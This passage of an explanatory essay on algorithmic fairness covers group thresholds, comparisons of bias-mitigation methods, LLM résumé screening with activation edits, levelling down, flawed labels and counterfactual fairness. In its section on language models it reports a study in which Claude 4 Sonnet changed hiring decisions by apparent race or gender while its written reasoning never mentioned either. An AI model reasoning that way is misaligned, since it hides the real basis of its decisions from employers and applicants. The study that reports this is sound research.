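| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The remaining differences between the sexes were not statistically significant. But the model hardly became better at identifying women with high incomes. The gap in false negatives closed because the model misclassified more high-income men as having low incomes.

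In theory, the method guarantees fairness only if both networks converge, and in practice they may not. Zhang and colleagues' first attempts often came closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds. They had to increase α gradually during training, and they warn that poor settings quickly make the process diverge.

### After training: group thresholds

Hardt and colleagues leave the trained model alone and change only the rule that turns scores into decisions. Suppose a different hiring model ranks the applicants from A more accurately than those from B. With a threshold of 0.6, its results for B match the original model's, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. In A, the results depend on the threshold as follows:

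| Threshold in A | Qualified selected, of 50 | Unqualified selected, of 50 | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 35 | 2 | 70% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 42 | 5 | 84% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 8 | 90% | 16% |

If the threshold is 0.6 for everyone, the true positive rates are 84% and 80%. To achieve equal opportunity, the employer can raise A's threshold slightly, until the model selects 40 of A's qualified applicants. This also lowers A's false positive rate, to perhaps 8%, so it does not achieve equalised odds.

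To meet equalised odds, the employer has to make some decisions at random. It interviews everyone from A who scores above 0.8, rejects everyone who scores below 0.5 and tosses a coin for each of the 16 people in between. Ten of them are qualified and six are not, so on average the coin tosses add 5 qualified and 3 unqualified people to the 35 qualified and 2 unqualified people already selected. The employer then interviews on average 80% of A's qualified people (40) and 10% of its unqualified people (5), the same rates as for B.

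In general, the procedure plots each group's true positive rate against its false positive rate for every possible threshold. Deciding some cases by coin toss can produce points below a group's curve but never above it. The procedure picks the point on or below every group's curve where errors harm the employer least. The group with the least accurate predictions therefore limits the result for everyone. In the example, the employer selects two fewer qualified people from A than it would with a single threshold of 0.6, and nobody from B gains.

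Randomness also means that two people from A with identical scores can get different decisions, the problem that the title of *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) refers to. Individual fairness allows random decisions only if similar people have similar chances, but here an applicant's chance jumps from zero to one half at a score of 0.5 and from one half to one at 0.8.

Post-processing needs only scores, true outcomes and group membership for a sample of past cases, then the score and group of each new applicant, so an organisation can apply it to a purchased product that it cannot retrain. The gains may be slight. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested such corrections on a vendor's early-warning system for students. One raised the true positive rate from 93.8% to 95.8% for students under 25 and from 97.9% to 98.8% for those aged 25 to 35, so the gap shrank from about four percentage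 points to three. A method that fitted a separate model to each group's scores changed almost nothing. Another correction raised the true positive rate for students of unknown gender from 67% to 72%, but their false positive rate rose from 29% to 42%, so the system overlooked more struggling students.

### Which method works best

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that earlier comparisons had been unfair to post-processing, which for years was widely assumed to be a crude baseline that more sophisticated methods could beat. These comparisons typically required post-processing to achieve exact equality while other methods only had to come close. They also started from base models of different quality, so another method could outperform post-processing simply because its underlying scores were better.

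Cruz and Hardt paired four standard types of model with five fairness methods, two that act before training and three that act during it. Together with the four unmodified types, this gave 20 combinations. They trained each combination 50 times with different settings in each of 11 scenarios, making 1,000 models per scenario and 11,000 in total. Most of the data came from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with tasks such as predicting income or health insurance coverage. The main comparison covered four racial groups.

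To compare the models on equal terms, they "unprocessed" each one by taking the scores of a model that had undergone some fairness treatment and choosing the group thresholds that made it most accurate, ignoring fairness. This showed how good the underlying scores were. They then post-processed the single model with the best scores, allowing gaps in error rates that ranged from zero to large.

The post-processed model matched or beat all the others at every permitted gap. Methods that act during training came closest, though one of them took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model. On three of the five main datasets, the most accurate scores came from a model that had undergone a fairness treatment, so these treatments were sometimes useful for improving predictions rather than for reducing the gap.

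The result has a theoretical explanation. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that if a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions, post-processing them is close to the best possible way of achieving equalised odds. Modern methods probably do produce such scores on ordinary tabular data. Cruz and Hardt looked only at equalised odds, did not test images or text, and did not include reweighing or adversarial debiasing among their five methods.

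Cruz and Hardt's experiments are direct evidence that, on tabular data, methods acting during training don't achieve the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but this has not obviously changed practice. Among the GitHub projects that *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) examined, 44.8% used methods that act during training, 37.9% used pre-processing and only 17.2% used post-processing. A recent overview, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), still holds that methods acting during training typically achieve the best trade-off, for the plausible reason that they optimise accuracy and fairness together.

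Newer tests qualify the earlier findings but do not overturn them. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) compared two post-processing methods and found that neither was reliably robust, as each did better on different datasets. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), which covers models that process images, found that ordinary training choices consistently affected both fairness and performance. These choices, which many earlier studies had kept fixed, include the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights. This supports Cruz and Hardt's complaint that a fairness method can look good or bad for reasons unrelated to fairness.

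If an employer has a table of applicant data and can legally use group membership, the sensible default is probably to build the most accurate model it can and then adjust the thresholds. The case for the other methods is stronger when either condition isn't met.

### Language models that read résumés

Many employers now give résumés to a large language model, which may answer "yes" or "no", rank the candidates or write a summary for a recruiter. The employer usually did not train the model, so it cannot reweight the training data or change how the model is trained. The model may not produce a score that can be compared with a threshold. A résumé also has no column for race or sex to delete, and the model can infer both from names, hobbies and turns of phrase.

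A résumé can still reveal a candidate's ethnicity and gender after the name is removed. To study this, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) added details such as languages, activities and hobbies to anonymised résumés. The details on each résumé pointed to one of eight combinations of ethnicity and gender common in Singapore, which both people and language models could recognise.

Researchers usually measure bias in this setting with paired résumés, which are identical except for a name or another sign of group membership. If the model recommends an interview for 60% of the résumés under one set of names and 50% under another, the bias is 10 percentage points. This test can be run without knowing who is qualified. But it is weaker than the group criteria, because a model could treat every pair identically and still select 45% of the real applicants from A and 24% of those from B.

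In open-ended text, bias can also lie in the wording. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) separated the factual content of résumé summaries from their evaluative framing, and found that differences linked to names arose mainly in the framing. These differences made later hiring judgements less stable. Adjusting a decision threshold cannot correct wording, so some researchers edit the text after it is generated. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026) found that such edits narrowed measured differences by gender and age in generated messages. Most of the benefit of its adaptive method came from editing more messages, and little from choosing better which message in a pair to edit.

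The simplest measure is to tell the model not to discriminate. Earlier experiments found that this worked, but Karvonen and Marks suspected that the test conditions were too artificial (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025). They took real résumés from IT workers, varied the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked several models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement on equal opportunity.

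With these simple prompts, bias was close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include:

- the company's name and the location of the job
- a description of the company's culture from its public careers page, for example Meta's or General Motors's
- in some tests, an instruction to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%

The instructions against bias stayed the same, but all the models showed bias, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. The difference for Mistral Small 24B, a model whose weights anyone can download, rose from 2 points to 11. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points with Meta's description. Whenever a bias emerged, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The bias persisted after Karvonen and Marks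 removed the language about diversity from Meta's page, so that language cannot be the whole explanation.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but demanding top candidates brought it back. In 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, its written reasoning never mentioned either.

Because instructions were so fragile, Karvonen and Marks intervened inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Characteristics such as gender often correspond to a direction in the space of these lists, so that moving along it makes the representation more "male" or more "female". The edit works as follows at each layer:

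1. Run the model on artificial texts about people from two groups, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its typical variation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
3. Calculate how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
4. When the model reads a real résumé, replace each activation v with v − (v·u − b)u, and do the same for the other characteristic.

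If the averages for "white" and "Black" lay at 3 and 1 along the race direction, the midpoint would be 2. Activations at 2.7 and 1.2 would both move to 2 along that direction and otherwise stay the same. Setting the value to zero would be simpler, but it badly damaged some of the models in preliminary tests.

Karvonen and Marks applied the edit to four open models. It reduced the bias to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all of them. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a university's alumni network, a clue the artificial texts had not used. That test compared alumni of historically Black institutions, such as Howard, with alumni of Georgetown and Emory.

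The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, and 1.1 and 3.7 for the two Gemma-3 models. With realistic prompts, it also raised the average acceptance rate of Gemma-3 12B from 53.5% to 67.0% and lowered that of Mistral Small from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but that can hardly be the whole explanation. Closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower group's rate would lift the average by only 6 points, so the edit must also have made Gemma-3 12B more lenient in general.

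The study covered two races and two genders, and its prompts lacked the detailed job description that a real employer would supply. Later work suggests that the biases it found will not hold for every model or characteristic. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which also used paired résumés, found that racial bias changed direction between generations of models and depended on the prompt. An employer that kept the same correction after switching to a newer model could therefore make the bias worse.

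*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) also found that models favoured women and Black candidates, but that they penalised candidates with disabilities. It traced these patterns to alignment, the stage of training that adapts a language model to behave as its developers want. Alignment shifted the model's internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired, and shifted those of gender and race towards higher odds. It is therefore risky to generalise from one characteristic to another. Karvonen and Marks did not test disability, and an edit that neutralises only race and gender gives no assurance about it.

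A method can also change a model's output without removing the underlying information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested several ways of changing the gender represented inside Llama-2-7B, an older open model. Adding a gender direction changed the model's preferred words in 92.6% of cases, but a separate classifier still recovered the original gender from the activations 99.3% of the time. A stronger method reduced that to 63.3%, but a classifier's accuracy in identifying people's professions fell by 6.7 points. The model's representations of gender and profession evidently overlap, so an employer that erased gender completely might also lose some of the information it needs about profession.

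### Group data and unequal treatment

Most of these methods require information that an employer may not have or may not be allowed to use.

| Method | Group data on past applicants | Group of each new applicant | What the employer must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Needed | Not needed | Training data |
| Reductions | Needed | Not needed | Training |
| Adversarial debiasing | Needed | Not needed | Training of a neural network |
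| Group thresholds | Needed | Needed | Use of the scores |
| Editing activations | Artificial texts suffice | Not needed | The model's internal workings |

Applicants may decline to state their race or disability, and EU law restricts the processing of such data. Agarwal and colleagues described achieving fairness without group data at training time as an open problem.

An employer that has the data may still not be free to act on it. If the threshold is 0.63 for group A and 0.6 for group B, someone from A who scores 0.62 misses an interview that someone from B with the same score would get. This looks very much like disparate treatment, and statistical accuracy is not necessarily a defence. Kamiran and Calders cite a 2011 ruling by the European Court of Justice that stopped insurers from charging women less than men, despite clear evidence that male drivers had more accidents. They therefore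 designed their methods to use group membership only during training.

Adversarial debiasing does not always keep group membership out of the decision. Zhang and colleagues built a small artificial example in which a model saw a person's group and one other measurement. The ordinary model gave both a weight of 0.7. After adversarial debiasing for demographic parity, the weight on the group became −0.6, so of two people with the same measurement, the one from the previously favoured group received the lower score. A model without access to the group can produce a weaker version of the same effect through proxies. In both cases, the unequal treatment is harder to see than separate thresholds for each group.

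Editing activations avoids part of the problem, since Karvonen and Marks needed no data on real applicants to find the directions for race and gender. The edit also pushes every résumé towards the same midpoint instead of applying a different rule to each group. But it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models generally do not have. The employer would also still have to know which real applicants belong to B to find out whether they now fare any better.

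## Where output constraints fail

A model can meet its fairness criterion and still treat people badly. Its labels may record the wrong thing, or an employer may reach equality by making one group worse off. A constraint can also harm the people it was meant to help, and an organisation that bought its model may be unable to address the cause of a disparity.

### The wrong target

Most criteria compare a model's decisions with the recorded label, so they can't reveal that the label itself is wrong. The best-known case is the health-risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, which used predicted cost as a measure of illness. Tools of this kind cover 200 million patients in total, and *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health* puts the reach of this one at over 70 million.

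Among patients with the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. A hospital that tested the score's calibration against cost would have seen little sign of this, because the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups.

Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate that correcting the bias would raise the Black share of patients in extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation shows the size of the problem. They tested the effect of a new label separately, with the tool's manufacturer. When the model predicted a mixture of health and cost instead of cost alone, the excess of chronic illness among Black patients with a given score fell by 84%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*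 describes the corrected version as more accurate and fairer, but cautions that the original findings concern one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

A hiring model can satisfy equalised odds on managers' ratings and still select qualified people at different rates in two groups. Suppose managers give a "good hire" rating to all 50 qualified people in group A but only 10 of the 20 in group B. In each group, the model selects 80% of the people rated "good hire" and 10% of the rest, which satisfies equalised odds. It selects 40 of the 50 qualified people in A. In B, it selects 8 of the 10 whom the managers recognised and, on average, 1 of the 10 they missed. The real true positive rates are 80% in A and 45% in B, but an audit based on the ratings would show 80% for both.

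The best reply is that this is an argument for better labels, and that error rates become informative again once the label is right. An employer with no better label can fall back on demographic parity, which doesn't use one. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell reserve demographic parity for such cases, in which past data are probably prejudiced and nobody agrees on the truth. Demographic parity is only a partial remedy, because a model trained on the same ratings would select more people from B but might still overlook those the managers overlooked.

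### Levelling down

A rule that two rates must be equal does not specify how high they should be, so an employer that rejects everybody satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for reaching equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else, and many regard it as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. The group thresholds in the previous section produced a mild case, in which the employer interviewed two fewer qualified people from group A and no more from group B.

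Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers can flag more of the borderline Black patients, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. A gap may remain when they reach the most false alarms they will accept. They can still close it by flagging fewer white patients, but the system then misses more cancers among white patients, and no Black patient benefits.

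Developers may make the better-off group worse off without noticing, because they usually look for the most accurate model that meets the fairness criterion. Changing a borderline decision reduces accuracy only slightly, since the model was nearly as likely to be wrong as right. Rejecting some borderline people from the better-off group and accepting some from the worse-off group therefore loses less accuracy than closing the whole gap by accepting more people from the worse-off group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) that this combination is optimal for a well-calibrated model.

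It is less clear how often this amounts to levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, two widely used fairness toolkits, and found that the worse-off group's rates rose while the better-off group's fell. They concede that this does not establish levelling down, because the loss may have been necessary for the gain. Levelling down is hard to identify from fairness reports, which often give only the gap between two groups and not the rate for each.

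The evidence on levelling down differs by type of data. In image recognition, Zietlow and colleagues found that most methods reduced the average true positive rate of every group. In *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues looked for the same pattern in tabular data and did not find it. They applied eight methods, including reweighing, adversarial debiasing and a correction for equalised odds, to 32 tasks with one protected characteristic each. In the 256 tests, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 164 and fell in 8, while the advantaged group's rate fell in 133 and rose in 19. Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off. It differs from levelling down because one group gains.

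*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) reports a worse outcome for thresholds chosen for equalised odds, where accuracy fell by a similar amount in every group. Both findings can be true because they rest on different measures. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the disadvantaged group's false positive rate usually rose along with its true positive rate. More of its members got the favourable result, including more who didn't qualify for it, so the model's accuracy for that group could fall.

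Meta's housing ads also provide evidence from a system in everyday use. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta adjusts the delivery of these ads so that the mix of people who see an ad matches the mix of those eligible to see it. The settlement counts views rather than people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as balanced. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads, with the adjustment applied to one ad in each pair. The adjustment brought the racial imbalance below 10% in every case, but the ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12.02% more. In four of six tests of a hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw less of it. The loss was avoidable, since splitting the advertiser's budget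 between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's method did.

Making the better-off group worse off is sometimes justified. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept it when a scarce good has gone unfairly to one group, as when a college has spent most of its sports budget on men. They also describe a county in Oregon that temporarily stopped issuing any marriage licences to press for same-sex marriage. Cancer detection is different because finding one patient's tumour does not prevent finding another's. Whether it is justified in hiring depends on whether the number of interview places is fixed. An employer with exactly 69 places must invite fewer people from A to invite more from B, but an employer that can add places cannot justify inviting fewer from A on those grounds.

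Their alternative is a minimum rate constraint, which requires every group to reach a set rate but doesn't require the groups' rates to be equal. In the threshold example, the true positive rates were 84% in A and 80% in B. A minimum of 80% would change nothing, whereas equal opportunity would take interviews away from qualified people in A. On census data about income, raising the minimum selection rate first increased the rate for women until it matched the rate for men, then increased both together.

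*OxonFair* (2024) describes a toolkit that can, for example, require a true positive rate of at least 70% for every group in a set of skin images. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests that an organisation that still wants equality can combine it with a guarantee that no group does worse than it would without any fairness rule. Chen and colleagues tried the simpler approach of applying a bias-mitigation method only to the disadvantaged group. Overall accuracy was about the same as when they applied it to everyone, and the overall selection rate was only about one percentage point higher.

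I think this reply succeeds against levelling down, but it has a price.

Requiring a minimum rate usually produces a less accurate model than using an ordinary fairness criterion that leaves the same gap between groups. Someone also has to choose the minimum and pay for the extra interviews or scans.

### The wrong policy

In their 2017 paper and in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that equalising error rates can harm the groups it is meant to help. Error rates depend partly on how risk is distributed within each group, so they can differ even when everyone faces the same standard.

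Suppose the hiring model's scores are perfectly calibrated and fall at three levels:

| Score | Group A: people (qualified) | Group B: people (qualified) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 (32) | 10 (8) |
| 0.4 | 40 (16) | 10 (4) |
| 0.1 | 20 (2) | 80 (8) |

Although the employer applies the same threshold of 0.5 to everyone, the true positive rate is 32/50, or 64%, in A and 8/20, or 40%, in B. The gap arises because a larger share of B's qualified applicants look unpromising on paper. To bring B's rate to 60%, the employer must also hire the ten people from B who score 0.4, of whom four will succeed and six will fail. If the six have given up other jobs and are then dismissed, the policy may have done B more harm than good.

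Error rates can also improve for irrelevant reasons. If 80 more people from B applied who had no chance of selection, B's false positive rate would fall from 2.5% to 1.25%, even though the employer treated everyone as before.

The argument holds under three conditions:

- The scores are equally reliable in both groups. If people from B with a score of 0.4 really have a 70% chance of success, the lower threshold corrects a mistake.
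- The label is right. A single cut-off for the health-risk score treated equal predicted costs equally, and still passed over sick Black patients.
- A wrong selection hurts the person selected. An unsuccessful interview costs an applicant an afternoon, but a loan that they can't repay may ruin their credit.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models how one round of lending changes a group's average credit score. For example, if repayment adds 50 points to a borrower's score and default subtracts 100, a loan raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. If the lender also loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it expects to profit only if that chance is above 80%.

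Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 people, with 20 at each of five chances of repayment: 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. The lender approves the safest borrowers first.

| Share approved | Lowest chance of repayment approved | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +7 |
| 40% | 70% | +8 |
| 60% | 50% | +3 |
| 80% | 30% | −8 |

Without a fairness criterion, the lender approves 20% of the group. A criterion that raises approvals to 40% helps the group. At 60%, the group still gains, but less than it would have without the criterion, and at 80% its average score falls. Liu and colleagues showed that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each help or harm a group, depending on the groups' scores and the costs. A lender that only maximises profit does not lower the group's average score if, as here, it is more cautious than the borrowers' interests require.

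These results are a reason not to assume that a fairness criterion helps, but they are not a general case against using one. The model covers a single round and counts only credit scores, not what borrowers did with the money. It also fixes the chance of repayment at each score, whereas Penn and Patty's model lets people respond to the institution's policy. Liu and colleagues found that fairness criteria do well in a wider range of cases when the scores underestimate the disadvantaged group, which is often the reason for adopting a criterion.

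### The wrong lever

Many organisations buy their models and can change only what they do with the output. Kelly McConvey and colleagues studied this situation in *Fairness Theatre*, using records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. Colleges buy early-warning systems to identify new students who may not finish their programmes, so that advisers can contact them. The vendor decides which features to use and what counts as success. The college is responsible for the results, but its contract generally prevents it from inspecting or retraining the model.

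McConvey and colleagues could not experiment on the vendor's system, so they built a replica of the same general type from 168,550 student records. They then treated the replica as closed and tested six adjustments to its output on 42,138 held-out records. In this study, "positive" means predicted to succeed, so a false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser contacts, and a false negative is a successful student who takes up an adviser's time.

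The adjustments differed enormously in how many predictions they changed:

| Adjustment | Age | Gender | Residency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GetFair: one new threshold for everyone | 1,189 | 942 | 942 |
| Decoupled classifiers: scores refitted for each group | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject option: uncertain cases decided by group | 1,693 | 1,688 | 1,141 |
| Bias scores: predictions flipped above a bias limit | 0 | 4,842 | 76 |
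| Bias mitigation: predictions replaced if they seem to depend on group | 86 | 0 | 706 |
| Group-balanced thresholds: half of each group predicted to succeed | 14,326 | 14,329 | 15,485 |

The reject option and bias mitigation both made the residency gap worse. Before any adjustment, the system predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic ones, a gap of 16 percentage points. Both methods treated the smaller group as disadvantaged, which here meant international students. The gap grew to about 21 points with the reject option and to 20 with bias mitigation, whose 706 changes all went to international students. The share of struggling international students whom the system missed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%.

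McConvey and colleagues reran both methods, this time defining the disadvantaged group as the one with fewer predictions of success. The reject option now favoured domestic students and narrowed the gap to 8.6 points, but it missed 49.9% of struggling domestic students, up from 43.8%. Bias mitigation changed nothing, because its later steps were also designed for a disadvantaged group that was in the minority.

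The new rule is still only a proxy for disadvantage. In an early-warning system, a prediction of success spares a thriving student an unnecessary label but leaves a struggling student without an offer of help. Even before the adjustment, thriving international students were less likely to be labelled unnecessarily, but struggling ones were more likely to miss out on help. They were therefore the advantaged group for only one of the two kinds of error.

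Group-balanced thresholds came closest to demographic parity, with 44% to 50% of students in each main group predicted to succeed. But they flagged about half of all students, and the college's advisers could handle only roughly 8% to 25%. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. Among international students who went on to succeed, the share correctly identified fell from 98.1% to 50.0%.

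The bias-score method nearly eliminated the gender gap in true positive rates by predicting success for almost everyone. As a result, the system missed 83.7% of struggling women, up from 56.1%, and 73.4% of struggling men, up from 40.6%. McConvey and colleagues call it "fairness theatre" when the figures on the college's dashboard converge but students face the same errors as before, or worse ones. They don't suggest that anyone intends to deceive.

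The study covers one college and a replica whose predictions may differ from those of the real system. McConvey and colleagues also had to adapt several methods, so some failures may come from their adaptations rather than from the published methods. The data did not include race or disability, and the exact error rates probably won't hold for other systems. The mistake about group size is more general, since any method that assumes small groups are disadvantaged will go wrong when they aren't.

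A college can avoid the worst of these results by checking each group's error rates and the number of flagged students before it adopts a method. It still could not correct the label, which counts students who transfer or leave for lack of money as failures, along with those who fail their courses. McConvey and colleagues therefore want colleges to negotiate for information about the training data, regular audits, remedies for excessive disparities and a right to have the model retrained. They acknowledge that a single college has little bargaining power and may lack the expertise to use such rights. If it can find the money, a college can also hire more advisers, which may help students more than a better-targeted list.

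## Procedural fairness inside the model

An applicant can object to what a model took into account, whatever its error rates. If a low score came mostly from the applicant's postcode, equal true positive rates are no answer to the complaint. Researchers have turned it into four requirements on the model itself, roughly from the simplest to the most demanding:

- The model does not use the protected characteristic.
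- It uses only features that people judge fair to use.
- It would have made the same prediction if the person had belonged to another group.
- It weighs features in the same way for similar people from different groups.

### Leaving out the protected characteristic

"Fairness through unawareness" means the model has no explicit access to a protected characteristic such as race. An inspector can check this by reading the list of inputs. It offers little protection, because proxies for the characteristic remain among those inputs. In Adult Income, a widely used set of US census records, Wang and colleagues point to the "relationship" column, which reveals the sex of about 11,000 people by describing them as "husband" or "wife".

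Unawareness can even create a disparity. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else.

Suppose, for example, that half of all drivers belong to the group, and that half the drivers inside it and half those outside it are aggressive. A driver's taste for red cars is one point for being aggressive plus one point for belonging to the group. The insurer can observe the taste but not the aggressiveness. If it ignores race, it has to predict the same 50% chance of being aggressive for everyone with one point, both calm drivers from the group and aggressive drivers from outside it. Calm drivers from outside the group have no points, so the insurer correctly predicts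 that they are calm and charges them less than equally calm members of the group. If it includes race, it can subtract the group's point and classify everyone correctly.

### Using only features people approve of

*Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2018) extends the question of which features are fair to use from protected characteristics to every feature. It defines a model's process fairness as the share of people who think it fair to use all of the model's features. Suppose 95 out of 100 people approve of using an applicant's degree, 90 approve of years of experience and 40 approve of postcode. A model with all three features scores at most 40%, and less if some of those 40 people object to another feature. Adding a feature can never raise the score, but it leaves the score unchanged if everyone who objects to that feature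 already objects to another one in the model.

People may object to a feature because it is outside the person's control, hard to measure reliably, private or irrelevant to the outcome. Little of this appears in the data, which is why Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people. They used two prediction tasks from US criminal justice. One was reoffending, with nine features from the COMPAS data. The other was whether someone stopped by New York police was carrying an illegal weapon, with 30 features. For each task they recruited 200 US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and asked three yes-or-no questions about each feature:

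1. Is it fair to use this information?
2. Is it fair if it makes the prediction more accurate?
3. Is it fair if it makes one group more likely than another to be falsely labelled high-risk?

The researchers included the second and third questions because people understand well whether a feature is private or voluntary, but are bad at guessing how it will affect decisions. The researchers therefore measured the effects in the data and asked people only to judge them. On both tasks, feature sets with high approval also produced fairly equal outcomes between groups, but some loss of accuracy was unavoidable.

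The method depends on who is asked, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues do not claim that Mechanical Turk workers are the right people. A follow-up, *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues, 2018), surveyed 576 people about the inputs to COMPAS. Respondents disagreed considerably, and their objections went well beyond discrimination.

Wang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a list of inputs does not show how the model uses them. Even if everyone approves of using years of experience as an input, the model could still give it more weight in group A than in group B.

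### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues ask what the model would have predicted for the same person in another group. In the notation of the hiring example, where X stands for an applicant's features, a model is counterfactually fair to an applicant from B if

P(D[G←A] = 1 | X = x, G = B) = P(D[G←B] = 1 | X = x, G = B)

D[G←A] is the decision the model would have made if the applicant had belonged to A. Finding it can require changing other entries in the applicant's record as well as the group, because group membership may have affected them. Working out which entries to change requires a causal model, which consists of a graph with arrows from causes to effects, an equation for each feature, and background variables for unobserved causes.

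Suppose employers take longer to give people from B a first job, so that equally motivated people from A have two more years of experience. With motivation measured in years to keep the sums simple, the equations are:

experience = motivation + 2 in group A
experience = motivation in group B

An applicant from B has four years of experience. The counterfactual takes three steps:

1. Infer the background variable from the evidence. The applicant's motivation is 4.
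2. Change the group to A and leave motivation alone.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on the group. The applicant would have had six years of experience.

A model that requires five years is not counterfactually fair, because it rejects this applicant but would have selected the same person in A. A model that requires a motivation of at least 4 selects the applicant in both cases. In practice, the first step gives only a range of probable values, so the definition compares probabilities.

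The simplest way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to use only variables that a person's group does not influence, directly or indirectly. Kusner and colleagues estimate such background variables for each person and train the model on them. They illustrated the method by predicting the first-year grades of law students, whose earlier grades and entrance exam scores may depend on race and sex.

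The requirement is very strong. If prejudiced employers make it harder for one group to find work, and people without work default on loans more often, then group membership is a cause of default. Even a perfect prediction of default would then fail the test. In the hiring example, if unequal schooling explains why only 20 people in B are qualified, the employer cannot simply select the qualified applicants. Kusner and colleagues consider this an advantage, since it removes the effects of past injustice from the target. They also think it makes the conflict between equal opportunity and predictive parity irrelevant, because both criteria rely on an outcome that group membership has influenced. An employer who needs someone able to do the job next month may disagree. Weaker, path-specific versions let group membership affect the decision through some routes, such as a genuine qualification,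 and block others.

The main difficulty is that an analyst must supply the causal model, and the data alone usually cannot settle whether it is right. An analyst who believed that group membership had no effect on experience would draw no arrow between them, and the five-year rule would then pass. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) warns that notions of fairness which clash with the real causal relationships can mislead. A counterfactual test with the wrong graph can mislead in the same way, although a graph at least makes the assumptions open to dispute. The choice of counterfactual matters too. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes criteria that do not rest on this kind of intervention, and shows with the law-school data that they can lead to a different choice of model.

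### Similar explanations for similar people

Wang and colleagues avoid causal graphs by comparing how a model arrives at its predictions for similar people. They use feature attributions, which measure how much each input contributed to one prediction. If the average score is 0.35 and an applicant gets 0.70, the attributions might be +0.20 for the degree, +0.10 for experience and +0.05 for postcode. Their main tool, SHAP, averages the change in the prediction when a feature's value becomes known over every order in which the features could become known.

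Their test works as follows:

1. Pick 50 people at random from one group and find the most similar person to each in the other group. Then do the same starting from the other group, which gives 100 pairs.
2. Calculate the attributions for everyone in the pairs, and put them in one set for each group.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole distributions and not only averages.
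4. Shuffle people between the sets many times and recalculate the distance. The score is the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one.

A score near 1 means that the two groups' explanations look alike. At 0.05 or below, Wang and colleagues call the model procedurally unfair.

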